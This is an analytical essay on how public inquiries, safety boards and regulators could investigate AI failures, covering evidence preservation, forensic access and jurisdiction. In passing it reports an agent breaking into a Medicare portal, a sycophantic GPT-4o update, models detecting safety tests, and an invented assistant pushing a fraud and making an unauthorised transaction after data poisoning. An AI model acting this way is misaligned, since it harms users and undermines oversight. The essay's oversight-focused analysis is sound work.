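In 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, which would review important systems before use, monitor them and investigate failures. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a national system for reporting AI incidents and more government capacity to investigate them. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence, but does not propose a new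 board. Without that right, a new board would have the same weakness as the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Existing regulators know their own fields, and some can already impose fines or recalls, so critics can reasonably ask why they should not investigate AI failures themselves. One reason is that a regulator may have contributed to the failure, as the NTSB found in Arizona. In the Medicare breach, both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to respond, and an independent board would have been better placed to examine the two together.

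A no-blame rule is more controversial. The families suing AI companies want someone held responsible, and a board whose reports they could not use in court might seem to protect the companies. In transport, though, other authorities can separately hold people responsible. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Many people will find that outcome unfair, but it was the prosecutors' decision, and a safety board with a different rule on blame would not necessarily have changed it. The case for a no-blame rule is strongest when the main need is for engineers to explain an unfamiliar failure, as with the Hugging Face attack, and weaker when a company may have knowingly ignored a danger.

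Another worry is that a board would always investigate after the harm had occurred. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise AI agents, which can take long sequences of actions without a person checking each one. This is a good argument against relying on a board alone, but continuous monitoring mostly shows that something has happened, and somebody still has to work out why and tell other developers.

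Staffing may be the hardest practical problem. The NTSB was 29 people short of the workforce Congress wanted in 2025, and about a quarter of its staff could retire within a year. An AI board would have to recruit from a small group of specialists whom developers pay very well. It could borrow engineers from the companies, as the NTSB does, but Boeing's missing study shows why it would also need its own experts and the power to demand documents.

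A board would need protection from the government too. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed under an executive order, so a new administration could remove all its members without asking Congress. The NTSB exists under a statute and its members serve fixed terms, which protects it better but not completely. President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

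## Can an inquiry report in stages instead of once at the end?

The NTSB publishes facts within weeks of a crash and the probable cause later. A public inquiry can also publish its findings in stages, without becoming a permanent agency. A rolling inquiry reports at regular intervals and can take a new subject each time. A modular inquiry divides one large subject into parts and reports on each. A regularly updated assessment revises its answers to the same questions.

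### Ten reports on digital platforms

On 10 February 2020 the Australian government told the ACCC, the competition regulator, to study digital platforms for five years and report every six months. The direction covered search engines, social media, private messaging, online marketplaces, digital advertising and firms that trade in data. The ACCC devoted each report to a subject from that list, starting with messaging apps in October 2020, followed by app stores, search, online shopping and social media.

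The ACCC's Digital Platforms Branch did the work. The government had set up the branch as a standing team after the ACCC's first platforms inquiry and funded it with about A$27 million over four years. The branch received around 293 public submissions over the five years, according to Clifford Chance's *From Inquiry to Action* (2025).

This design coped well with a technology that nobody had in mind at the start. The direction did not mention AI, and ChatGPT came out almost three years later. But the ACCC also had to consider market trends, and its final report, *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), has 66 pages on generative AI. Leveson, with a single report to write, gave the internet about one page. An inquiry that is free to choose its subjects can still choose badly, though. None of the ten reports was mainly about payments for news, even though Meta announced in March 2024 that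 it would not renew its Australian deals.

Later reports mostly confirmed earlier ones. The ACCC examined search engines in 2021 and again in 2024, after ChatGPT had given people another way to look things up. Rijo noted in *Explaining ACCC* (2026) that Google had 94 per cent of the Australian market both times. The second look was worthwhile because many people expected AI to weaken Google, and the 2021 figure could not show whether it had. The final report also updated the ACCC's work on messaging, app stores, online shopping and advertising technology.

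The ACCC gave each report to the treasurer before the public saw it, and the wait for publication grew from 23 days for the first report to 84 days for the last. The last wait was longer than the average gap between Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026.

### Prompt reports, slow laws

The ACCC's three platform inquiries made 35 recommendations, but only six came from the five-year inquiry, according to the *Joint statement ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry 2020-2025* by DP-REG, a group of Australian regulators. The most important were in the fifth report, which the ACCC published in November 2022. The ACCC called for a ban on unfair trading practices, duties on platforms to deal with scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, and an independent body to settle users' complaints. It also wanted the power to write binding competition rules for the most powerful platforms.

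The ACCC wanted those rules in place before any breach because lawsuits are slow, and a platform that loses one can sometimes achieve much the same result by other means. It had counted about 260 competition cases and investigations against large platforms in G20 countries since 2010. Apple replied that such rules might cause an "unintended chilling of market dynamism and innovation", and Meta made a similar argument. The ACCC answered that a dominant company has less reason to innovate when it has few rivals.

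The government supported the proposals in principle 13 months after publication. Parliament passed a law against scams in February 2025, but the ban on unfair trading took longer. The ACCC first proposed a ban in 2019, and the Treasury consulted on the idea in 2023 and 2024 and on a draft bill in 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). The ban will therefore start almost eight years after the ACCC first proposed it.

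Rijo found that the competition rules had not reached Parliament by September 2026. In June the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said the agency would rely on its existing powers until the rules arrived (Sinha and Maguire, *ACCC to use mix of tools on digital platforms until regulation arrives*, 2026). Ministers had also asked the industry to write voluntary complaint-handling standards by July 2024, but it had published none by March 2025.

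The ACCC cannot take credit for every reform on its list. The list includes tougher penalties for unfair contract terms, which Parliament had approved shortly before the fifth report came out. The 2019 inquiry is more likely than the fifth report to have led to that change.

Reporting every six months therefore kept the evidence up to date but did not make Parliament act any sooner. But it would have been hard for an Australian minister to call the subject out of date, as Matt Hancock did when he cancelled the second part of the Leveson Inquiry, because the latest report on platforms was never more than a few months old.

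### Three ways to divide a pandemic

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, has given each of its ten modules its own hearings. Hearings for the first module, on how well the country had prepared, opened in June 2023, a month after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over. She published the first report in July 2024, 38 months after Boris Johnson announced the inquiry, and the second, on political decisions, in November 2025.

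Sweden started much sooner. On 30 June 2020 its government appointed a commission of experts led by Mats Melin, a former judge. The commission published its first report 168 days later, on the most pressing question at the time, why so many elderly people in care had died. It criticized the slow start to testing in its second report, in October 2021, and published its final report in February 2022.

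The Dutch Safety Board, a permanent body that also investigates accidents, split its pandemic investigation into three reports, mainly by date. The first, in February 2022, covered events up to September 2020. The second, in October 2022, continued to July 2021, and the third, in October 2023, looked at the measures taken over the whole period. The board has legal power to obtain evidence, and its only purpose is to prevent disasters or limit their effects. The Institute for Government contrasts this purpose with that of the British inquiry, which must produce a full factual account as well as lessons.

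Only the Swedish commission reported while its government was still fighting the disease. Its first report came out during the second wave, but much of it concerned old weaknesses in elderly care, such as too few trained staff and too little medical support. Reporting early was of limited use for these problems because they would take years to fix, and thousands more people in Sweden died that winter.

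The first Dutch report arrived as the country was lifting its restrictions, so its lessons applied mainly to the next pandemic. Norris writes that the Netherlands was already carrying out the board's recommendations, but does not say how many. The reports did not settle the matter politically, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament started its own inquiry, which can question ministers under oath.

Hallett's first report was also meant for the next pandemic, and in that sense it was not too late. She found that Britain had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, influenza, and recommended a national exercise at least every three years. The government ran one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. If the inquiry had saved everything for a final report, ministers would have waited until at least 2027 for this advice. Reporting on preparedness first was sensible because nobody knows when the next pandemic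 will start.

In the second report, Hallett accepted an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Officials can no longer act on that finding, but it still gave bereaved families an answer they had wanted for more than five years.

An inquiry can also divide its work by purpose. After contaminated drinking water killed people in the Canadian town of Walkerton in 2000, an inquiry heard from victims and assigned blame in its first part. In its second part, it worked out how to protect the province's water. The Institute for Government cites the inquiry as an example of a clearly focused design.

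### An assessment with updates

The *International AI Safety Report* began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025. By the autumn, the writers had decided that one report a year was not enough because policymakers needed more timely evidence, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

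Two shorter updates came out before the next edition. The first, dated 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025), covered what AI systems could do and what that meant for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The full second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February.

The finding on how long a programming task AI could handle changed between the editions. In early 2025, AI agents could reliably complete only tasks that would take a human programmer less than ten minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because "often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the half-hour estimate was clearly out of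 date within ten months.

Bengio and colleagues also reported that safety tests before release had become harder to trust, because models more often detected the tests. A reader who had only the first edition might have trusted a good test result too much.

Updating a report can also mean dropping topics. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because a new United Nations panel would look at the wider effects. That may be sensible, but anyone who relied on the first edition's findings about privacy has to look elsewhere to learn whether they still hold.

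More than 30 people write the report, over 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. The report assesses evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Its writers do not investigate companies, and they cannot demand documents or question witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers comment on drafts, although the writers have the final say. The writers could summarise published research on AI agents that break into computer systems, but they could not have established what OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal.

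| Example | Interval between reports | Who did the work | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC on digital platforms | About six months | A standing branch of the regulator | Ten reports, 2020 to 2025 | Contributed to laws on scams and unfair trading; competition rules still to come |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry | 16 months between the first two | A judge with a temporary legal team and staff | Separate reports on its modules, from 2024 | Probably helped bring about a national exercise |
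| Swedish Covid commission | Ten months, then four | A temporary panel of experts | Three reports, 2020 to 2022 | Early criticism of elderly care, with few quick remedies |
| Dutch Safety Board on Covid | Eight months, then 12 | A permanent investigation body | Three reports, 2022 to 2023 | Some recommendations under way |
| *International AI Safety Report* | From six weeks to almost nine months | More than 30 writers, with outside experts | Two editions and two updates | Hard to trace, since it recommends nothing |

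### A permanent office that was still late

A permanent expert body avoids an inquiry's slow start, so it ought to be faster. The US Congress created one in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to advise members on science and technology. The OTA produced about 750 reports and other studies before it closed in September 1995. Towards the end it had around 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

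Members of Congress still complained that the office was too slow. A full assessment usually took between 18 months and two years, and a Congress lasts only two years, so a committee could vote on a subject before receiving the study it had requested. Most of the time went on the study itself, which included assembling an advisory panel, consulting the interested groups and sending drafts to outside reviewers. Those steps also made the reports hard to dismiss as partisan.

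The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could report quickly when the question was narrow. In March 1983 President Reagan issued an order that allowed much wider use of lie detectors on government employees. A House committee chairman asked the OTA whether the machines worked. The OTA published its review that November, about eight months after the order, and found little scientific evidence to support using them to screen employees. Reagan suspended that part of the order in early 1984. The review was not the only reason, since Congress had already voted to delay that part, but it came out while members were still arguing about the subject.

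The office also gave members briefings, testimony and background papers while its long studies were under way, so its publication dates make it look slower than it was for the committees that used it. But a permanent body removes only the delay at the start. Someone still has to choose smaller questions or release part of the answer early for the work to keep up with a vote or a new product.

Being permanent did not protect the OTA either. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, promised to cut spending, and defunded the office the following year. They did not repeal the law that created it, so the OTA still legally exists.

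### Staying open to check the response

The Infected Blood Inquiry investigated how NHS treatment had infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis C, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Brian Langstaff, the judge who led it, published the main report in May 2024 but kept the inquiry open for a later stage to see how the government responded.

The chair could do this because the terms of reference told the inquiry to consider the "nature, adequacy and timeliness of the response of government". Ministers presumably meant the response to the infections, but Langstaff took the phrase to include the response to the inquiry's own recommendations. The Institute for Government points out that other chairs cannot do the same unless their terms contain something similar.

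After victims complained about delays in paying compensation, Langstaff held more hearings in May 2025 and published an additional report that July. By then only about 460 people had received their full compensation. His recommendations included letting people apply without waiting for an invitation. Ministers accepted several of the recommendations later that month.

This was much faster than the first response to the scandal, which took decades. It worked partly because Langstaff already knew the evidence and could call ministers back to explain themselves in public. A new inquiry into the compensation scheme would have had to start from the beginning. But ministers may be less willing to include such a phrase in the next inquiry's terms now that they have seen how a chair can use it.

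### What staged reporting costs

Each stage adds work for the people who give evidence. In July 2024 the ACCC (2024) asked for submissions on its tenth report by 23 August, although the ninth was not due until the end of September. Apple and Meta have lawyers who can handle overlapping consultations. A small business or a charity may stop making submissions, and later reports would then rely more heavily on evidence from the companies under examination.

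Public bodies bear this cost too. By December 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had cost more than £192 million and held over 200 days of public hearings. The government had spent another £100 million responding to it, more than half of that on lawyers, according to the Institute for Government. NHS National Services Scotland has set up a permanent team to deal with three inquiries, two of them on Covid-19, and has spent £9 million on legal services since 2021. Some of this expense comes from the inquiry's enormous subject, but modules can add to it, because a witness whose work touches several of them may have to prepare evidence for each.

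Readers can also tire of repeated reports. The Treasury's three consultations on unfair trading drew 79, 53 and then 49 responses. The fall might be a sign of fatigue, but it is weak evidence because the last consultation was open for only two weeks and concerned a draft bill. The effect of repetition on ministers is probably a bigger problem. When a regulator makes the same recommendation in several reports, a minister can learn that ignoring it has few consequences.

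An early report may also reach a conclusion too soon. In 2021 the ACCC found that letting users of European phones choose a search engine had made little difference so far, but Google was then changing the design of the choice screen after complaints from rivals. The ACCC attributed the poor result partly to the design and to the pandemic's effect on phone sales. It still recommended a power to require choice screens in Australia, and it returned to the subject in 2022 and 2024.

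That is harder for a judge-led inquiry. If a chair criticises an official in the first module and hears evidence in the sixth that puts the official in a better light, the criticism has already damaged the official's reputation. The chair may also be reluctant to admit the error. Early findings are safer when they concern undisputed facts or gaps in the law than when they assign blame.

Finally, reporting in stages requires continued funding and support. The ACCC's inquiry ended on the date in its original direction, although Cass-Gottlieb wanted to keep monitoring both the services it had examined and new technologies, according to the ACCC's *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed*. ACCC staff still published a further review in December 2025, covering AI agents and fake reviews. The *International AI Safety Report* depends on the British government for much of its administration.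 The House of Commons business committee has promised a series of reports on AI, but its members lose their places when Parliament dissolves for an election, and their successors may prefer another subject.

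## Can an inquiry examine a model that has been changed or withdrawn?

Reporting in stages can keep an inquiry's conclusions current, but it does not preserve the evidence. Canada's privacy commissioners tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while ChatGPT still ran on them, but an outside investigator who starts later may have nothing to test. Anthropic warns its customers that requests to retired Claude models will fail.

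### What an investigator needs

The evidence left by an AI incident is in files, which several companies may hold. The table draws on two sources. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains how to work out why an AI agent failed, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears.

| Evidence | What it can show | How easily it is lost |
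|---|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Whether the fault lay in the model itself | Durable, but usually only the developer has them |
| System instructions | Whether the developer had told the model to behave that way | The developer can rewrite them at any time |
| Safety filters | Whether a check failed or was missing | They can change while the model's name stays the same |
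| Connected tools | What the model could do, and whether a tool misled it | Other companies may update them |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model relied on false or malicious text | They change whenever someone edits the source |
| Conversation and action logs | What the user asked and what the system did | Companies often delete them on a schedule |
| Internal test results | What the developer knew, and when | Durable if the developer keeps them |

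The weights alone may not explain a failure. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system instructions, which an investigator with only the weights would have missed.

Even a developer with all the evidence may be unsure what caused a problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators therefore also need a log of what the developer changed and when.

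The first evidence to disappear is the data in the chips' working memory, which may last less than one request. The full text that the model received, including the instructions and any retrieved documents, usually disappears next, once the model has answered, unless someone has logged it. The weights and training data last much longer and often reveal more about the cause, but the developer holds them, and the person who was harmed may have only a screenshot.

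### Why rerunning the prompt proves little

An investigator without the original system might ask the current product the same question. If it gives the same dangerous answer, the fault needs fixing now. A safe answer is much weaker evidence of what happened before.

A developer may have changed a model, or the software around it, before an inquiry can test it. OpenAI, for example, added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles. In March 2026 a judge in a copyright case ordered the company to hand over 88 million records of answers from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Tests of the filtered product could not have replaced those records.

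A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 1,000 attempts. An investigator who asked the question 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only safe answers (0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times). The investigator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If users asked the question a million times a day, they would get about 1,000 dangerous answers.

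A hundred safe answers can be evidence that a fault is not common. If the chatbot failed one time in 20, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts would be only about 0.6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that every attempt repeats the original conditions. A failure that emerged after months of conversation might never recur in response to a single question, so the investigator would need the whole conversation.

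The randomness in a model's answers has also become harder to control. Developers have often let customers adjust a setting called temperature, which affects how much the answers vary. Anthropic removed that setting and two similar ones from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026.

### Outside, partial and full access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what investigators can conclude depends above all on what they can reach.

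| Access | Who usually has it | What they can examine | Strength of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | A regulator or an outside response team | Questions, answers and timing | Can show a pattern of harm, but seldom its cause |
| Partial | A business using another company's model | Logs, instructions, retrieved documents and tool records | Can reconstruct events and rule out some causes |
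| Full | The developer | All of this, plus the weights and training data | Can support a stronger claim about the cause |

They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, which has partial access, finds that a suspect document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. The developer, with full access, traces the behaviour to corrupted examples in the data used to adapt the model.

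The regulator can only study the assistant's answers and experiment on a model that imitates it. It can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but it can't tell whether the model or the information it received was at fault. It also learns that the developer has since updated the model.

Nobody has yet tested this method on a range of real investigations, and the techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are only approximate in large models. Even with better techniques, the developer would usually be the one with full access, and it may be liable for whatever it finds. Uber had the same conflict of interest when it simulated its own fatal crash.

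Dehghantanha and Homayoun's most useful proposal is probably "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of which version, settings and retrieved documents produced a given answer. The record would tell an investigator which system to examine, though it would not explain a failure. In principle, a developer could provide it without revealing the model's weights.

### What developers keep now

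In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore run a retired model again for an investigator.

But the promise is voluntary and may end if the company does. It does not mention conversation logs, old system instructions or safety filters, so a revived model might behave differently from the product people used. It also gives outsiders no right to use the model. A model still in training, as the OpenAI model was when it broke into the Medicare portal, might not count as being in significant internal use.

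Less is known about other developers. In late 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. That is one observer's impression, and a company may keep old weights without saying so. Futurism reported that several lawsuits blaming GPT-4o for deaths were still pending when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT. A withdrawn model is not necessarily deleted, but after the withdrawal the families could no longer test it in the product their relatives had used.

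Logs are more easily lost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored. The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine came months after their deaths, so a 30-day log would have been deleted by then, although chats saved in a user's account can last longer.

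A public inquiry could easily arrive even later, because only its chair can compel evidence, and ministers can take months to appoint a chair.

The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an attacker could corrupt an agent so gradually that the logs expire before anyone notices. The Act also doesn't specify that logs must cover an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it passes to other agents. The EU has postponed these logging duties, along with others, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that an AI agent does not necessarily count as high-risk.

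California and New York require developers to report some serious incidents, but a company could report an incident on time and still lose the evidence if it had no duty to keep it. None of the rules that Perez surveyed fully sets out such a duty.

In the United States, a lawsuit can be a stronger safeguard. On 13 May 2025 the judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The duty to keep new records ended on 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the records it had already saved, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025).

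A court order cannot recover what a company has already deleted, and the parties may argue for years about what remains. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI has said it limits the sharing of logs to protect users' privacy.

### Who could compel a company to hand it over?

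The chair of a British statutory inquiry can demand documents and "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. That wording seems broad enough to cover a model's weights, or a session in which the inquiry's experts test the model. It is harder to use this power against a company abroad.

In *UCPI DL v Sir John Mitting* (2026), the High Court ruled in June that an inquiry chair can lawfully summon a witness who lives overseas. The case concerned a former police officer whom the undercover policing inquiry wanted to question in London. The judges reasoned that the offence of not attending happens largely in Britain: "where there should be a witness, there is an empty chair". But they acknowledged that nobody can force such a witness to travel and that Britain cannot seek extradition for the offence.

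The judgment leaves more doubt about whether an inquiry can demand a foreign company's files. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its powers to make KBR, an American company with no business in Britain, produce documents held abroad. The High Court said that public inquiries were different, partly because an inquiry's witnesses must have some connection to the events, but it did not have to decide a case about company records. A developer that sells its chatbot in Britain would have a weaker argument than KBR, but its American parent could still contest the demand, and the inquiry might run out of time before the courts ruled.

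Asking an American court for help may not work either. US law lets a federal court order someone in its district to provide evidence for a foreign "tribunal", as the legal scholar Silberman explains. In the early 1970s, a Canadian commission of inquiry into a forestry project in Manitoba sought such an order in northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic now have their headquarters. The courts refused because they did not consider the commission a tribunal, with the Ninth Circuit ruling on the appeal in *Manitoba Commission of Inquiry v. Zeigler* (1973).

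In a 2022 dispute about private arbitration, the US Supreme Court described a tribunal as an "adjudicative body that exercises governmental authority", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *How should the United States Supreme Court have decided in the controversy* (2022). Public inquiries have governmental authority but do not decide legal disputes, so they would probably fail this test too. A foreign court has a better chance, as the Ninth Circuit allowed a Japanese court's request to go ahead in *In Re Letters Rogatory from the Tokyo District, Tokyo, Japan* (1976).

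Regulators have had some success across borders, but slowly. Australia's online safety regulator ordered Twitter to report by March 2023 on its efforts against child abuse material. Twitter then merged into X Corp, which argued that it did not have to comply. An appeal court ruled against X in July 2025, as MLex's *X ruling proves tech companies must accept Australian rules* (2025) reported. A case over X's incomplete answers was still in court three years after the deadline, according to the law firm Sprintlaw's summary. In Britain, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American forum, for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay.

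The Southport Inquiry, into the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024, had similar trouble with X. The company sent an executive to testify by video link but refused to disclose the killer's messages without a legal order (The Independent, *X boss explains why 'horrific' video viewed by Axel Rudakubana wasn't removed*, 2025).

In April 2026 the Southport Inquiry recommended that statutory inquiries be able to get online data through Ofcom, as coroners already can when a child has died, and that the power be extended to cover perpetrators' accounts (Roe, 2026, *The Southport Inquiry recommends extending powers under the Online Safety Act*). The recommendation concerned social media, so Parliament would need to make clear that any new power also covered conversations with chatbots. Even then, the power would not give an inquiry access to the model itself.

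US bodies have the most direct legal route to the leading American developers, since a congressional committee can subpoena their records under domestic law. An inquiry elsewhere may do better to start with businesses and public services in its own country. A hospital or bank that uses an American model may have the logs, instructions and retrieved documents, which would give the inquiry partial access without a dispute over jurisdiction.

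### Privacy, trade secrets, security and cost

OpenAI objected to the 2025 preservation order on privacy grounds, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that it affected hundreds of millions of users. This objection is serious because someone who tells a chatbot about an illness and then deletes the conversation has good reason to expect it to be gone.

The same case also produced a workable compromise. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. When OpenAI later proposed to search those and hand over only the relevant ones, the court insisted on all 20 million. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the court considered the smaller number, the removal of personal details and an order protecting confidential material adequate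 safeguards.

An inquiry into one death would need much less, perhaps one person's account and a record of the system at the time. An inquiry into discrimination would need a larger sample, and removing names might not conceal the identities of people who had described their lives in detail. A British inquiry also could not rely on the logs saved for the American lawsuit, because the final agreement excluded requests from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

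Developers have good reason to worry about giving out weights, because anyone who stole them could copy the model and remove its safeguards. But an inquiry does not need its own copy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests supervised access on the developer's premises, or a special connection through which investigators can run tests. The British and American AI safety institutes set a precedent when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The inquiry could publish its conclusions and keep the technical details confidential.

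Supervised access only works if the inquiry can trust that the developer is showing it the right model. When an incident comes to light, the developer could give the inquiry a hash of the weights, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The inquiry could later check the hash to confirm that the file had not changed since then. It would still need records from the day of the incident to confirm that this was the model people had been using.

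The cost of preserving a model depends on whether the company has to store it or keep it running. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a "small and low-cost first step", but says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. An inquiry might need the model for only a few weeks of testing. The developer would also have to keep the filters, instructions and other software used with it. Engineers who understood the old system might need time to get it working again.

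## Which design would suit AI systems that change every few months?

The design of an inquiry has to start with its purpose. An inquiry meant only to identify missing laws, for example, does not need a preserved model. The Institute for Government wants ministers to decide at the start whether an inquiry is mainly for policy change, lesson learning, truth telling or a longer forensic investigation. It found that ministers often avoid this choice, and that inquiries trying to do everything rarely do it all well.

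### Match the inquiry to its purpose

The Medicare breach could have justified three of these four kinds of inquiry. A policy inquiry would ask whether companies should have to report such incidents. A lesson-learning inquiry would ask how OpenAI's agent got into the portal and how other developers can prevent similar breaches. A forensic inquiry would establish who at OpenAI and in the government knew about the breach, and when. There was little need for the fourth kind, truth telling, because as far as anyone knows the breach hurt nobody. The Australian committee covered parts of the other three in about three months, along with data centres and artists' pay.

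Policy inquiries depend least on any particular AI model. Ireton (2025) writes in *Forensic, Policy, and Truth-Telling Inquiries and UK Public Inquiry Reform* that they can rely on commissioned papers, public submissions and expert panels instead of detailed witness testimony, and that a subject expert is often a better chair for them than a judge. The British business committee's 36-day report on gaps in the law was close to this approach. But Ireton warns that statutory inquiries into policy can slip into a courtroom style out of habit. She classes the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as a policy inquiry, despite its public hearings.

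The pace of releases matters most when an inquiry is meant to learn lessons. Investigators need the model or good records of it, and the lessons have to reach developers before they have rebuilt the product. Engineers will probably speak more freely if the report does not assign blame.

A new AI model does not make the evidence used in forensic inquiries or truth telling out of date. Forensic inquiries depend on emails, test results and the memories of the people who made the decisions. They take longer, partly because of warning letters. Truth telling depends on the people who suffered the harm, and it can run alongside another kind of inquiry, as when the Covid-19 and Post Office inquiries collected personal accounts outside their formal hearings.

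A death after months of conversation with a chatbot might call for all four. Separate reports with separate deadlines would then work better than a single report delayed by its slowest part.

### Seven design choices and what they cost

A permanent staff, like those at the NTSB and the Dutch Safety Board, would save the months that British inquiries spend finding a chair and an office. Permanent staff would also remember what they had learned from earlier inquiries. The Cabinet Office asks every inquiry's secretary to write a paper on lessons for the next one. At least 25 inquiries have finished since it began asking, but the Institute for Government found that very few had produced a paper.

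In *Public inquiries: are they fit for purpose?*, a briefing paper for the Nuffield Foundation, Williams (2026) proposes making the public inquiry a standing institution. A permanent Council of Inquiries would advise Parliament, which could order an inquiry if ministers failed to. The main cost of permanent staff is paying them between incidents, which is expensive for AI specialists. A new government could also cut their budget, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

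An order to preserve evidence has to come on the first day, because a developer may routinely delete its logs after 30 days. Aviation rules similarly protect wreckage, and a judge issued a similar order for ChatGPT's records in 2025. A British inquiry has no powers until it has a chair, so a regulator or standing body would need the power to issue the order. The order would intrude on users' privacy, since the company would have to keep conversations they had deleted. Limiting it to the accounts, dates and model version involved would reduce that intrusion.

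The NTSB's preliminary reports are the precedent for publishing facts about a month after an accident. Without such a report, the company's account may be the only one available. But an early account may be wrong, as the first account of the attack on Hugging Face was. Williams notes that some inquiry chairs separate what they are certain about, what they are fairly sure about, and disputes they cannot resolve. An early report on an AI failure could do the same, and mark the facts that come only from the developer.

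Deadlines for whole inquiries often slip. The Post Office inquiry was supposed to report in 2022. In *Public inquiry reform must be targeted at the right problems*, McKee and Pannell blame such delays partly on governments and other organisations that are unprepared to respond. Deadlines for the organisations that hold the evidence may therefore work better. Within a week of starting, a review of the safety failures at a Champions League football final asked roughly 30 organisations for statements of their position and gave them 14 days to reply. But a company in a hurry may send a vague statement written by lawyers, or one that it later has to correct. Without a penalty, it may send nothing, as Tesla did for years.

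Retesting findings when a new version comes out would keep people from relying on results that no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues proposed this rule for verification organisations, and evaluators already run quick tests before some releases. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, but the tasks were not enough to find the limit of its abilities. Such quick tests cannot show that a model is safe, and someone has to keep writing harder ones.

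Expiry dates for version-specific findings seem to have no exact precedent among public inquiries, but METR's work comes close. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside four developers and stated the four-week period it covered. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days later, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Because METR gave the date, readers could see that the finding did not cover those two models.

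An expiry date would give a company a reason to wait for a damaging finding to lapse. One solution is to keep the finding in force until the company allows a retest. Only the claim about current products would expire, and the record of what happened would remain.

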